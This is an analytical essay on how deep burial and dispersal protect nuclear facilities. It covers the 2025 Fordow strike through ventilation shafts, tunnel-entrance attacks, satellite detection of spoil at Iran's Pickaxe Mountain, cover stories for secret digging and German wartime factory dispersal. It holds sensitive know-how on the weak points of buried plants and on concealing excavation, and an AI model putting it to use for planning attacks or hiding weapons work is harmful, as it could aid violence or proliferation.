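Fordow lies under 260 to 300 feet (roughly 80 to 90 meters) of rock, according to Scientific American. By the published figures, a single GBU-57, the bomb built for Fordow, could not reach the hall through undisturbed rock. It would stop 20 to 30 meters short if it penetrated 60 meters, and more than 60 meters short if it penetrated 18.

### The strike on Fordow

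American planners dealt with this problem by using two ventilation shafts that the Iranians had already built. The plant at Fordow, which had about 5,000 square meters of floor space and some 3,000 centrifuges according to CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, could not operate without fresh air. Planners worked on it for more than a decade after Iran acknowledged its existence in 2009. Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025) reports that two officers of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that works on countering weapons of mass destruction, studied its weak points full time.

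On 22 June 2025 seven B-2s dropped 14 GBU-57s on Iran. Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon* (2025) says that twelve fell on Fordow and two on Natanz. At Fordow, six bombs were aimed at each of two shafts. Janes reports that Iran had spent the preceding days capping the shafts with concrete. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the first bomb knocked the cap off and later ones flew down the open shaft at more than 1,000 feet (300 meters) per second before exploding inside the complex.

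Satellite images showed six neat holes in the ridge, in two groups. Twelve bombs probably left only six holes because several went into the same opening, which fits Caine's account.

The strike is therefore weak evidence about how much solid rock a GBU-57 can get through. Lerner (2026), in *Why Last Year's Bunker-Buster Success May Not Be Repeated At Pickaxe*, points out that a builder can route air through angled or bent passages, which give a falling bomb no straight path. Since the strike, Iran's planners have had good reason to build them that way.

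### How badly the bombs damaged Fordow

At least four incompatible descriptions of the result appeared within days. Michigan Public (2025) confirmed that there was a leaked assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The Council on Foreign Relations recorded what the two governments claimed.

| Who | Assessment |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Fordow and the other sites "completely and totally obliterated" |
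| General Caine | Extremely severe damage at the sites; too early to say what was intact |
| DIA, as leaked | Limited damage to Fordow's centrifuges; program set back "a few months" at most |
| Iranian government | No irreversible damage to the underground complex |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The DIA's "few months" was an estimate of the delay to the whole program, which had people, material and possibly spare centrifuges elsewhere, so even the total loss of Fordow might not have set it back by years. The DIA also wrote its assessment within days, before anyone could have examined the hall.

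Later statements suggested heavier damage. Grossi said the day after the strike that he expected very significant damage, given the size of the explosions and how sensitive centrifuges are to vibration. In early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated that the program had been delayed by one to two years. Rodgers's satellite study found the bombed sites almost idle months afterward. That could mean the hall was wrecked, or that it was damaged and Iran saw no point in repairing it while American bombers could return. Most likely, the strike put Fordow out of action, but the claim that it was "obliterated" went beyond what anyone could know.

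Damage underground is generally hard to judge from above. A hole in a ridge shows where a bomb entered but little about the damage below. 19FortyFive reported that US intelligence concluded during the 2026 campaign that it had overestimated the destruction of Iran's missile launchers and underground facilities by at least 50 percent.

### Isfahan's tunnels and functional kill

At Isfahan, US Tomahawk cruise missiles wrecked buildings on the surface, and the IAEA reported that tunnel entrances had been hit. The United States did not try to reach the tunnels from above. Caine reportedly told senators that the tunnels were too deep for the GBU-57 to be effective.

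Hitting the entrances is an attempt at a functional kill, which stops a plant from working without necessarily destroying the underground hall. *Why Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a tough target for the US* (Babayani, 2026) reports that some analysts consider this the realistic aim against a very deep site. A plant at any depth needs entrances for people and machines, as well as air, electricity, communications and drainage. All of these have to reach the surface somewhere, and the depth of the hall doesn't protect those points.

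Power is a good example. Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would need about 600 kilowatts, based on Habib's figure of 200 kilowatts per 1,000. A few diesel generators inside the mountain could supply that, so cutting the outside power line might not stop the centrifuges. But the generators would need fuel, air and an outlet for their exhaust. The IAEA said that the sudden loss of power from the June 2025 strikes might have damaged centrifuges in Natanz's underground hall, which the bombs had not hit directly.

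Entrances are also easier to hit than halls. They show up in satellite images, and much smaller bombs can close them. TWZ's *Bunker Busters With Winged JDAM-ER Kits Could Allow For Near Horizontal Strikes* calls dropping guided bombs into tunnel mouths a well-established tactic, and explains that bombs with wings could fly in at a shallow angle and get further down the tunnel before exploding. An attacker that knew where the tunnels ran might also collapse shallow stretches leading to a deep hall.

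But the owner can dig the entrance out again. If a strike fills 30 meters of a tunnel that is 6 meters wide and 6 meters high, it leaves about 1,100 cubic meters of rubble. A loader that clears 50 cubic meters an hour could remove it in about 22 hours. The crew would also have to prop up the broken roof and look out for unexploded bombs, so the work would more plausibly take weeks than a day. That is still a small job for an organization that dug the whole tunnel.

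Evidence from Iran supports this. Israel bombed the routes to Fordow on 23 June to make access harder, but satellite images taken six days later showed an excavator and workers beside one of the shafts. At Isfahan, vehicle traffic before the second round of attacks in February 2026 shows that Iran was working at the entrances again within eight months. The date anyone first got back inside is not clear from the traffic.

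By then Iran had started closing the Isfahan entrances itself. Images from early February 2026 showed them packed with soil, which muffles a blast and slows soldiers trying to get in. The soil also made it harder for Iran to get in. That is tolerable for a store that nobody needs to visit for months, but an enrichment plant could not work that way for long because its staff have to come and go.

Keeping a plant closed therefore requires repeated strikes of the kind Glaser and Fetter proposed. These strikes need few heavy bombs, but a ceasefire can make each new strike politically damaging.

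### Bombs are scarce and better ones take years

The Fordow raid used up a large part of the small US stock of GBU-57 bombs. Forecast International says the United States had 20 in 2015 and estimates that fewer than six may have remained after the raid. The real number is secret, and the Air Force may have bought more since 2015 than this estimate assumes. But *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) also says the United States would need more of the bombs, among other things, before another attack on a deep site.

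Production is slow because few factories can forge the case. Shephard's *US Air Force seeks additional suppliers of bunker bomb warheads* reports that only two companies supply it to the Air Force, which planned in June 2026 to award up to four contracts to expand production. Demand is also growing. In *Bunker Busters* (October 2026), Park argues that these weapons were once used only for a few special targets but are now mainstream, because America's adversaries have responded to its precise bombs by moving more of their activities underground.

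The Air Force is developing a replacement, the GBU-76/B Next Generation Penetrator. Breaking Defense's *Air Force taps ARA, Boeing team for next-gen bunker buster prototype* (2025) describes a two-year contract to build prototypes, and TWZ expects that work to run until the end of fiscal year 2028. The Air Force asked for a warhead of no more than 22,000 pounds (10 tons), so it is evidently not relying on a much heavier bomb to improve penetration. A 2010 briefing on the idea included a version with its own engine.

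DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also asked for ways to break rock by steering or amplifying shock waves inside the ground, according to Peck's *Pentagon looks to reinvent the bunker-buster bomb* (2026). It asked only for ideas, so any weapon is probably many years off. A secret live-fire test at a tunnel complex in New Mexico is a nearer prospect, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency hired a builder for it in February 2026. TWZ reports that CNN's sources linked the test to Iran's deepest sites, but CNN could not confirm that it had taken place. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) says a Pentagon agency has hurried to test munitions that may go deeper than the GBU-57.

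In November 2026, Iran's state broadcaster argued in Press TV's *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) that the site's depth and geology put it beyond the reach of any available weapon. Iran would say this even if it were false, because the claim may discourage an attack. But the published figures for the GBU-57 give no reason to doubt it as long as the bombs have to go through solid rock.

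An owner can deepen a site much more easily than an attacker can build a bomb to reach it. On a mountainside that rises at 30 degrees, a level tunnel gains about 58 meters of cover for every 100 meters it runs inward, so going from 90 meters of cover to 180 takes roughly another 156 meters of tunnel. By Young's equation, an attacker would need a 265-ton bomb to match this with the same shape and speed. The owner still has to dig without revealing the site, and deeper tunnels bring problems with air, heat and water.

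### Nuclear weapons against deep targets

A 300-kiloton nuclear weapon releases some 120,000 times as much energy as the GBU-57's roughly 2.5 tons of explosive, so by the cube-root rule it does the same damage about 50 times as far away.

The National Research Council's 2005 study, still the main public assessment, reported a Defense Department estimate of 10,000 known or suspected hard or deeply buried targets worldwide, some under more than 300 meters of rock. It concluded that conventional penetrating bombs could not reach many of the most important ones and that only nuclear weapons could threaten them.

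It also found that a nuclear weapon needs to penetrate only three meters to put most of the available shock into the ground, while a burst at the surface sends much of its energy into the air. Burying the weapon by a few meters reduces the explosive power needed to destroy a deep target by a factor of 15 to 25.

However, three meters of earth does not contain the fallout. According to the study, no penetrating weapon could go deep enough to avoid mass casualties on the surface. *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), which announced the results, says that an attack in a heavily populated area could kill a million people or more.

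The study came out while Washington was arguing over a proposed weapon, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator. Medalia (2005), in *Bunker Busters*, a report for Congress, explains why the two sides disagreed about whether it made nuclear war more likely. The weapon might prevent a war by convincing an enemy that its bunkers were not safe. If that failed, a president would have one more situation in which using a nuclear weapon seemed worthwhile. Congress refused to fund the project, and the Bush administration dropped it later in 2005. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype*, reports that Congress has since authorized $57 million for fiscal year 2026 for a prototype of a new nuclear weapon for deeply buried targets.

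Using such a weapon to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons would mean starting a nuclear war to prevent a possible later one. A state that builds below the reach of conventional bombs relies on its rivals finding that unacceptable, and so far no rival has made such an attack.

### Survival or delay

Depth protects a store better than a working plant. Sealed containers of uranium need no air, power or staff, so closing the entrance does them little harm, and they will still be there when somebody reopens it. If the tunnels are too deep for bombs to reach, the attacker can destroy or remove the contents only by sending in troops.

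Burial protects a working plant less well. Fordow was one of the best-protected enrichment plants in the world, and it apparently stopped working in a single night because it needed ventilation. A better-designed plant might keep its hall and machines intact through a similar raid, but it would still lose production for as long as the attacker kept its entrances shut or its power off. For a plant, depth mostly provides delay, though the delay can be very valuable. Israel's bombs could never have reached Fordow, so for Israel acting alone the plant had long been in the zone of immunity. The United States could reach it, but the attack required a bomb made for the purpose, the only aircraft able to carry it, and more than a decade of planning, during most of which Iran ran the plant.

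## How digging reveals a buried site

An owner can dig deeper more cheaply than an attacker can build a bomb that can reach that depth. But the crew leaves most of the excavated rock near the tunnel entrance, where satellites can photograph it.

### What comes out of a tunnel

Even a modest tunnel produces a lot of rock. A tunnel 6 meters wide and 8 meters high, the size of the entrances at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, produces 48 cubic meters of rock per meter of length, or 48,000 per kilometer. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space because of the gaps between the pieces, so the crew has to remove some 72,000 cubic meters. That would fill 6,000 trucks carrying 12 cubic meters each. If the crew advances 4 meters a day, a plausible pace for blasting through hard rock, the kilometer takes 250 days to dig, and 24 loaded trucks leave the site each day.

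This spoil covers 14,400 square meters, about two soccer fields, when piled 5 meters deep. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose images are free, records the ground in pixels 10 meters on a side, so the pile would fill 144 of them. An observer with only free images could therefore see the pile but not the trucks hauling the spoil, because a truck is smaller than one pixel.

Digging also takes away much of the advantage of a small plant, because an underground plant needs an access tunnel that it wouldn't need in an ordinary industrial building. Habib's plant of 1,000 centrifuges needs about 500 square meters of floor. Digging a hall of that area 6 meters high removes only 3,000 cubic meters of rock, but a 200-meter access tunnel with the same cross-section as before adds another 9,600. Together they come to nearly 1,600 truckloads, about three quarters of them from the tunnel.

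The trucks need roads, and on a steep slope crews have to cut them into the hillside. The tunnel also needs concrete. Lining the walls and roof half a meter thick along its one-kilometer length would take about 11,000 cubic meters, or nearly 1,400 mixer loads. Wet concrete begins to set within hours, so builders usually mix it on or near the site, in a plant with silos and heaps of sand and gravel. Even a fence can require a lot of earthmoving. *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (Albright and Burkhard, 2025) describes how crews at Pickaxe Mountain had to level broken ground and dig drainage trenches before they could put up wall panels.

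A searcher has less to look for once the builder has finished and tidied up. *Fire in the Hole* (Levi 2002), a paper on weapons against buried targets, lists what remains: entrances, power lines, air vents, people coming and going, and vibration from machinery. Most instruments for detecting these have to be close. Ground sensors could pick up machinery through 40 to 120 meters of rock. A gravity sensor could find a tunnel 10 meters across under 45 meters of rock, but only from about 100 meters above the ground. Magnetic sensors could detect a power line from as far as 40 kilometers away, though not from orbit. These figures are more than twenty years old, but a rival that cannot fly over the country or send people in still has its best chance during the digging.

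Levi also warns that digging reveals a site only if someone is watching at the time. A state that digs while it has no enemies, or while nobody suspects it, may finish unnoticed. Archives of satellite images have since reduced this problem, because an analyst who comes to suspect a place today can see what it looked like years ago.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran began digging at Pickaxe Mountain in late 2020 to replace the above-ground centrifuge assembly hall that had burned at Natanz. The new site is about 2 kilometers south of the Natanz enrichment plant and has two entrances on the east side of the mountain and two on the west. Rodgers counts a fifth entrance, on the south, which had a bank of earth in front of it in 2025 and did not seem to be in use.

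Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) made the site public in *Iran’s Natanz Tunnel Complex*. They expected the halls inside the mountain to be deeper than Fordow's, while the main halls at Natanz are only about 8 meters down. They thought the mountain had room for far more than an assembly plant. A Western intelligence official told them there was strong reason to believe Iran was building an enrichment plant inside, but they could not confirm it.

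#### How deep it is

The most common estimate, 80 to 100 meters, comes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. Its analysts based it on the size of the spoil piles "and other satellite data", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023). Iran has kept digging since then (Gambrell, *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026), so the estimate may be out of date even if it was right.

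The Irish Times' *Suspected Iranian nuclear site may be beyond Trump’s reach* (2026) gives a much larger number, which it credits to the Institute for Science and International Security. It says that the chambers are about 2,000 feet (600 meters) deeper under granite than Fordow's. The number probably comes from misreading the institute's comparison of the two mountains' peak elevations. According to the Jerusalem Post, the institute put the peak of Pickaxe Mountain at 1,608 meters above sea level and the peak above Fordow at about 960, a difference of some 650 meters. A mountain on higher ground can have a higher peak without having more rock above its tunnels. For example, if the entrances at Pickaxe Mountain were at 1,500 meters (an invented figure) and the tunnels ran level, the floor of a hall directly under the peak would be only 108 meters below the summit.

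CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) objects to the lower estimate too. It argues that the amount of spoil cannot show how deep a site is, because a tunnel produces the same amount whether it runs level, up or down. The amount doesn't show the layout either. The 72,000 cubic meters of spoil in the earlier example could come from a kilometer of tunnel, or from 300 meters of tunnel leading to a hall 168 meters long, 20 meters wide and 10 meters high. If both tunnels ran straight and level into a mountainside that rises at 30 degrees, the short one would end beneath about 170 meters of rock and the long one beneath about 580 meters, provided the mountain were tall enough. If the long tunnel instead sloped downward by one meter in ten, it would end another 100 meters deeper, with no extra spoil.

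The objection is right about spoil but may be slightly unfair to the estimate, since the analysts also used other data. A map of ground heights would narrow the range considerably, because it shows how much rock lies above the level of the entrances. Spoil still helps in estimating how much space the builders have dug out, though this is getting harder at Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran has been flattening the piles and hauling rock away.

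#### Six years of images

CSIS also studied six years of radar images of the site. A radar satellite, which works at night and through cloud, sends out pulses and records how strongly the ground reflects them. Flat desert reflects little, while walls, vehicles and hard roads reflect a lot, so comparing images from different dates shows where something has changed. CSIS combined the radar images with Sentinel-2 images, which can show freshly exposed soil, and found three phases.

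| Period | What the images show | Likely activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Heavy construction and much newly exposed soil | Digging tunnels and cutting roads |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | Less change, apart from new work in late 2025 | Consolidation, then walls and stronger entrances |
| From January 2026 | Heavy use of every road at once, more hard surfaces, less exposed soil | Building inside the tunnels and hardening the entrances |

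In 2026 the roads were busier than at any earlier time in the site's history. Radar reflections became stronger, while the amount of bare soil fell. Excavation normally exposes soil, so heavy traffic with less bare soil suggests that crews were mostly bringing things in. Sharper images from July and August showed new concrete on the roads and around the entrances, and smaller spoil piles.

Much of the visible work has gone into the entrances, which are the easiest part of a deep site to attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update Iran Continues to Harden Its New Natanz Tunnel Complex* (2022) shows that by May 2022 Iran was lengthening them and covering one of the extensions with earth. The Jerusalem Post reports that in February 2026 workers were pouring concrete over the western extension, and that a reinforced structure they had built at an eastern entrance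 could carry more rock and soil. The entrances also have a U-shaped bend, which could stop a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and weakens the shock wave from an explosion outside.

The builders have had trouble with one eastern entrance, where water keeps running out. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, suspect that the crew met unexpected geology. Tunnelers are often surprised by what they find, even when the mountain belongs to the country they are digging for.

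#### The same images, two conclusions

Rodgers concluded that Iran had sped up work at the mountain after the June 2025 strikes. Albright and colleagues found no expansion of the site or acceleration of the work in images from the same summer. They thought the new wall and the work on the entrances were normal for the late stages of a project under way since 2020. The later radar study partly supports them, because it places those months in the quieter second phase, although it also notes the changes Rodgers saw.

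The disagreement mattered politically because in April 2026 President Trump gave Iran's attempt to rebuild "at a totally different location" as a reason for going to war. Analysts said he clearly meant Pickaxe Mountain, according to the New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. If Albright and colleagues are right, the work that looked like a response to the bombing was mostly the continuation of an older plan.

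#### Where it stands now

*What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain* (Albright, 2026) judged in July 2026 that the site was not yet operational. CSIS reached the same view in September, having seen continuing construction, no tightening of security, and only construction vehicles. In February, Albright's institute had reported smaller vehicles and closed trucks near the entrances, which may mean that Iran had started to equip the interior. But the institute could see only one probable ventilation shaft, with power lines, and doubted that this was enough for enrichment.

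None of this can settle whether centrifuges are already inside, as *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports. Grossi said in September that satellite images showed movement around the complex but that his inspectors still did not know what was happening in it, according to *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (Ynet, 2026). The IAEA has never been allowed in. Iran told the agency in November that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the United States was threatening Iranian nuclear facilities, the Associated Press reports.

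By late November 2026 the United States had not bombed the site. Trump said on 26 November that it would "definitely" be a target if American attacks resumed, but also that there had been no "real activity" there recently (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the busiest year on record, unless work has slowed since August or Trump meant nuclear activity rather than construction.

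### Seeing a site and knowing its purpose

Pickaxe Mountain has a second tunnel complex, smaller and older than the main one, whose purpose is also unknown. Albright's institute found it in 2007, and Iran has never let inspectors visit it. The complex lay dormant for more than a decade before work resumed around 2020. In August 2025 workers were covering its entrances with thick concrete slabs and soil. Albright and Burkhard think Iran probably built it as an emergency store for uranium or centrifuge equipment, but eighteen years of satellite images have not confirmed this.

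Western intelligence did better at Fordow. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before the United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, while it was still under construction. The IAEA later found that satellite images showed building work there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Iran told the agency that the site had been one of several emergency centers for government bodies, and that its nuclear organization took it over only in the second half of 2007. If that is true, nobody could have identified an enrichment plant from the earliest images, because Iran had not yet decided to put one there.

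Fordow's layout took longer to establish than its purpose. Israel Hayom's *What is Iran's secretive Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) says detailed knowledge of the interior came from plans that Israeli agents took from Iran's nuclear archive in Tehran in 2018. No comparable plans of Pickaxe Mountain are public.

The United States got a different result at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. According to a congressional report that Levi quotes, American intelligence agencies learned of a large underground complex there in the second half of 1996. At the end of 1997, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it had not determined the site's function, but that it could be a nuclear facility by 2003. The United States pressed for access, and in March 1999 North Korea agreed to inspections in return for at least 500,000 tons of food aid.

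The American team that visited in May 1999 found a large complex of empty tunnels. A second visit a year later found no sign of nuclear activity either. Earlier reports had said North Korea removed equipment from the site, so the absence of machines proved little. The shape of the tunnels was better evidence, since the North Koreans could not easily have changed it before the visit. The State Department said the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a reprocessing plant, though the complex could be adapted with a great deal of work.

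It is still unclear what North Korea meant to use Kumchang-ri for. North Korea received a large amount of food for letting the United States see the site, where it found an empty tunnel. If the United States had bombed the site instead, it would have risked a war and might never have learned that the complex held no reactor.

### When digging can pass as something else

States dig tunnels for many reasons, and a secret tunnel is particularly easy to explain if it is on a military base. People expect a base to have guards, fences and strong entrances, and they aren't surprised when the state refuses to discuss it. Fordow was on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who also run the country's missile program.

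Outside observers have watched a new site take shape near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, but are unsure what it is for. Cook reports that work became visible in December 2025 and that a road to the tunnel area had appeared by January 2026. The first tunnel was taking shape by April, and a second was visible about two months later. By 24 November the site had a perimeter wall, checkpoints, at least four active tunnel entrances and what looked like a place to store explosives. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks it may be a missile base, because its location and entrances resemble those of other Iranian bases. Albright's institute says that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out". Both could be right, since a large base can have more than one use.

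Calling a site a missile base does little to protect it in a war, because an attacker may want to destroy missiles as much as centrifuges. The cover story is most useful in peacetime, when an attacker needs a reason to strike and a missile base is a weaker reason than a bomb program.

A working mine can explain the trucks and spoil as well as the tunnel. An old mine may be even harder to recognize as a weapons site, because most of the digging happened long ago and, as Levi notes, a searcher might detect only the work of adapting it. But the choice of sites is limited, since mines are where the ore is and few were dug to provide large, dry, stable halls. A centrifuge plant also needs steady power, clean air and specialists who have no obvious reason to work at a mine. If the spoil at a supposedly working mine grows for years while no ore leaves, the cover story becomes less believable.

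Neither kind of cover helps much against an informant or a stolen document. Both can also fail if inspectors get access, which is one reason refusing a visit makes outsiders more suspicious. Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2025 that satellite images could not show what was happening at Pickaxe Mountain and that inspectors should check on the ground. CSIS agrees about the images but points out that Iran was keeping the inspectors out.

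### The cost in time

Digging deep takes years, and a rival can watch the site throughout. The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same place about every five days, so they have had about 440 chances to photograph Pickaxe Mountain in the six years since work began, although clouds spoil some images. Iran has had no working plant there in that time. Fordow began enriching uranium at the end of 2011, about four years after the date Iran gives for its decision to build the plant, and some of the digging had been done before then.

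China's 816 plant is the extreme case. In the 1960s China feared attack by both the United States and the Soviet Union and moved much of its military industry into the mountains of the interior. In 1967 it began to hollow out a mountain near Fuling, in what is now Chongqing, for a reactor and a reprocessing plant to make plutonium. By Chinese accounts, about 60,000 soldiers worked on the project over the years. They dug about 20 kilometers of tunnels, with about 104,000 square meters of floor space and a reactor hall nearly 80 meters high.

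Workers dug out about 1.5 million cubic meters of solid rock, roughly 31 times as much as for the one-kilometer tunnel. That is almost 190,000 truckloads at the same rates as before. The digging alone took about eight years. In 1984, after seventeen years of work, the government canceled the project with most of the construction finished and much of the equipment installed. The danger of war had receded by then, and China was cutting back military production.

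The Fuling plant never made any plutonium. China had meanwhile built another plutonium plant, this one above ground, at Guangyuan in Sichuan. The Guangyuan reactor was running by the mid-1970s, although work at that site started later than the digging at Fuling.

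## Dispersing a program over many sites

A government that cannot spend years building underground can spread its program across several ordinary buildings and hope an attacker will not find and destroy them all. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the sites do the same work or different work.

### Spare capacity and points of failure

Spreading a program over several sites gives it spare capacity if the sites do the same work, but adds points of failure if each site does a different necessary step.

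In June 2025, Iran enriched uranium at both Natanz and Fordow, so each site was a partial backup for the other. But enriched uranium leaves the centrifuges as a gas and has to be converted to metal before it can go into a bomb, and Iran's main plants for doing this were at Isfahan. According to CSIS, the strikes that month destroyed them. Even if a whole hall of centrifuges had survived, Iran would have had to replace those plants to make a weapon, unless it had another one in secret.

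A stock of material can temporarily replace a duplicate site. If an enrichment plant has six months' supply of uranium gas, it can keep running for six months after an attacker destroys the plant that makes the gas, which may be long enough to build a new gas plant.

Owners often end up with sites that each handle one stage of the work, even when duplicate sites would protect the program better, because splitting up an existing plant mostly means moving the equipment already there.

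### What each extra site needs

Guarding extra sites takes more fence and more staff. A square compound 400 meters on a side needs 1,600 meters of fence. Four separate compounds with the same total area, each 200 meters on a side, need 3,200 meters. In general, dividing a square site into n equal, separate squares with the same total area multiplies the length of fence by the square root of n. Even the smallest site needs at least one guard on duty at all hours, which takes about five people, allowing for shifts, leave and sickness.

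Splitting a program across sites also duplicates much of its equipment. Every enrichment site needs pumps, backup power and apparatus for feeding gas in and drawing it off, whether it has 200 centrifuges or 2,000. It also needs people who can run and repair this equipment, and a program with only a dozen of them can staff one plant well but not several.

Shipments multiply fastest when an owner combines the two kinds of dispersal. A program with three successive stages, each at its own site, needs two regular routes. If the owner duplicates every stage and wants each site to be able to supply either site for the next stage, the number of routes rises to eight. The managers also have to keep designs and schedules consistent across six sites, which means more calls, messages and visits.

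A rival that already watches one site can find others by tracking where its trucks go and whom its managers call. Every site also adds people who might talk, which raises the risk of a leak, as Grimes's model describes.

A dispersed program can also have many sites exposed at once, because its headquarters has to keep records of what each site does. In September 1991, UN inspectors in Baghdad found a large collection of papers from Iraq's nuclear program. Iraqi forces surrounded them in a parking lot for four days before letting them leave with the papers, which identified Al Atheer as the main center for designing the bomb.

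### German aircraft factories in 1944

The best-measured case of dispersal is the German aircraft industry in the Second World War. Investigators for the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) inspected factories, examined captured records and questioned the people who had run the industry.

Before the war, Germany's Air Ministry limited most factory buildings to about 7,000 square meters and spaced them out so that one cluster of bombs would not wreck a whole plant. According to Gilbert's *The Air Offensive Against Germany*, plants usually had two places for making each part. The industry could also build about twice as many aircraft as the air force wanted, and most factories worked a single shift.

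The ministry finished a plan for much wider dispersal in 1942 but did not act on it. Factory owners thought dispersal would be inefficient, and the high command disliked planning for defense. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when American bombers with long-range fighter escorts began hitting every known aircraft plant.

Otto Saur, who directed the dispersal, planned to break up 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones. The industry had reached about 300 by the end of the war. Gilbert puts the number at 329 and says the moves took place in March and April 1944. Engine makers spread from 51 plants to 249 between April and August.

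German aircraft production still rose, from 15,596 aircraft accepted by the air force in 1942 to 39,807 in 1944, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945). Dispersal explains only part of the increase. Germany had planned it months before the heaviest raids, had spare factories and could add shifts, and concentrated on small fighters, which take less work to build than bombers.

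Germany built 53,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, and the Survey estimates that it would have built about 18,000 more without the bombing. The Survey attributes about half the loss to wrecked factories and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On those figures, Germany lost to dispersal about one in eight of the aircraft it could have built without the bombing. But the Survey thinks the total loss would probably have been as large or larger if the industry had stayed where it was. Dispersal therefore saved roughly as many aircraft as it lost, though any estimate of what Germany would have built without the bombing is partly guesswork.

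The inefficiency had several causes. One senior official estimated that dispersal required 20 percent more workers, for jobs such as transport, inspection and chasing late deliveries. The airframe industry, which built aircraft without their engines, employed about 425,000 people in October 1944. If the estimate applied to all of them, about 70,000 were needed only because of dispersal. The industry did not have enough experienced managers to run hundreds of small plants, and toolmakers could not keep up with the demand for new assembly frames. Any design change had to reach every workshop that made the part. Junkers, one of the largest manufacturers, said that moving its engine production into tunnels set it back three months.

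Duplicates helped when bombs hit a site that handled one stage of production. In May 1944 a raid knocked out the Posen factory that made all of Focke-Wulf's tail sections. Two other companies built Focke-Wulf's fighter under license and had identical tails in reserve, so the committee running the program sent those to Focke-Wulf while it set up new workshops.

#### Hidden from the bombers

Dispersal also made the factories much harder to find. The Allies had fairly good information on the industry until the end of 1943, and then lost track of many of the new locations. They estimated that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, which was little more than half the true number.

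Workshops in forests were the hardest to find. At Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 people built wings, noses and tails for jet fighters in 21 wooden buildings. The workers painted the roofs green, and the treetops met overhead. Allied photo interpreters noticed that the Germans were using the nearby highway as a runway, and Allied fighters destroyed many jets half hidden beside it. But the Allies never located the exact site of any forest factory.

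The aircraft maker Messerschmitt compared one of these factories with one of its underground plants.

| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Working space completed | 5,600 square meters | 2,500 of 4,200 square meters |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost in Reichsmarks | 700,000 | 4,076,000 |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

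The underground plant cost about 13 times as much per square meter of working space. Germany built many underground factories anyway, because managers of dispersed plants wanted to reunite production and could not do so safely on the surface. At Nordhausen, where the tunnels held rocket and engine production, concentration-camp prisoners did much of the work and thousands of them died.

These results partly reflect how inaccurate bombing was. Only about 20 percent of the bombs that American crews aimed at precise targets fell within 1,000 feet (300 meters) of the aiming point. A small workshop was therefore hard to hit even if the Allies knew where it was. A modern guided bomb can hit a particular building, so a small site now depends mostly on secrecy for protection.

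#### What could not be split up

Germany failed to disperse its synthetic oil industry, which turned coal into fuel in huge connected plants. Up to 350,000 people repaired and rebuilt the plants and tried to move production elsewhere, but this work was still incomplete when the war ended. Bombers attacked Leuna, the largest plant, 22 times. It repeatedly resumed partial operation, sometimes within days, but its output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Synthetic plants produced 175,000 tons of aviation fuel in April 1944 and 5,000 tons in September.

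The aircraft industry also had bottlenecks that dispersal did not remove. A few foundries made the complicated castings for jet engines, and spreading assembly over three hundred workshops was of little use if they all depended on those foundries. The Survey concluded that destroying the foundries could have seriously hampered jet production, but the Allies recognized this only late in the war.

#### The railways become the target

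In a large factory, most parts move from one building to the next. After dispersal, they had to travel by rail, sometimes for hundreds of kilometers, and the Allies could bomb the railways without knowing where any of the workshops were.

Heavy attacks on the German railways began in September 1944. Weekly loadings fell from about 900,000 freight cars in August to 550,000 by late December and 214,000 by early March 1945. Shipments of parts to dispersed factories were disrupted early because they traveled in small lots that had to be sorted in marshalling yards, which were among the main targets. Coal shipments held up better for a time because they often moved in full trains.

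Underground plants had the same weakness. Daimler-Benz moved part of its engine production into a gypsum mine at Neckarelz, near Heidelberg, but the mine took its power from the local network and depended on the railway for supplies. On 23 March 1945 a raid on a nearby railway bridge also damaged the mine's power cables, water supply and access road, though only a few rocks fell inside. The managers concluded that an underground plant was hopeless in wartime unless it had its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line.

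The Survey calls the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. Gilbert is less convinced, noting that Germany sent more than a thousand trains through some of the worst-bombed yards to prepare its December 1944 offensive. But army trains had priority over other traffic, so their movement proves little about whether an aircraft wing could still reach an assembly plant. By January 1945 a fuel shortage had also ended production of nearly everything except jets, so it is hard to say how much of the final collapse the attacks on the railways caused.

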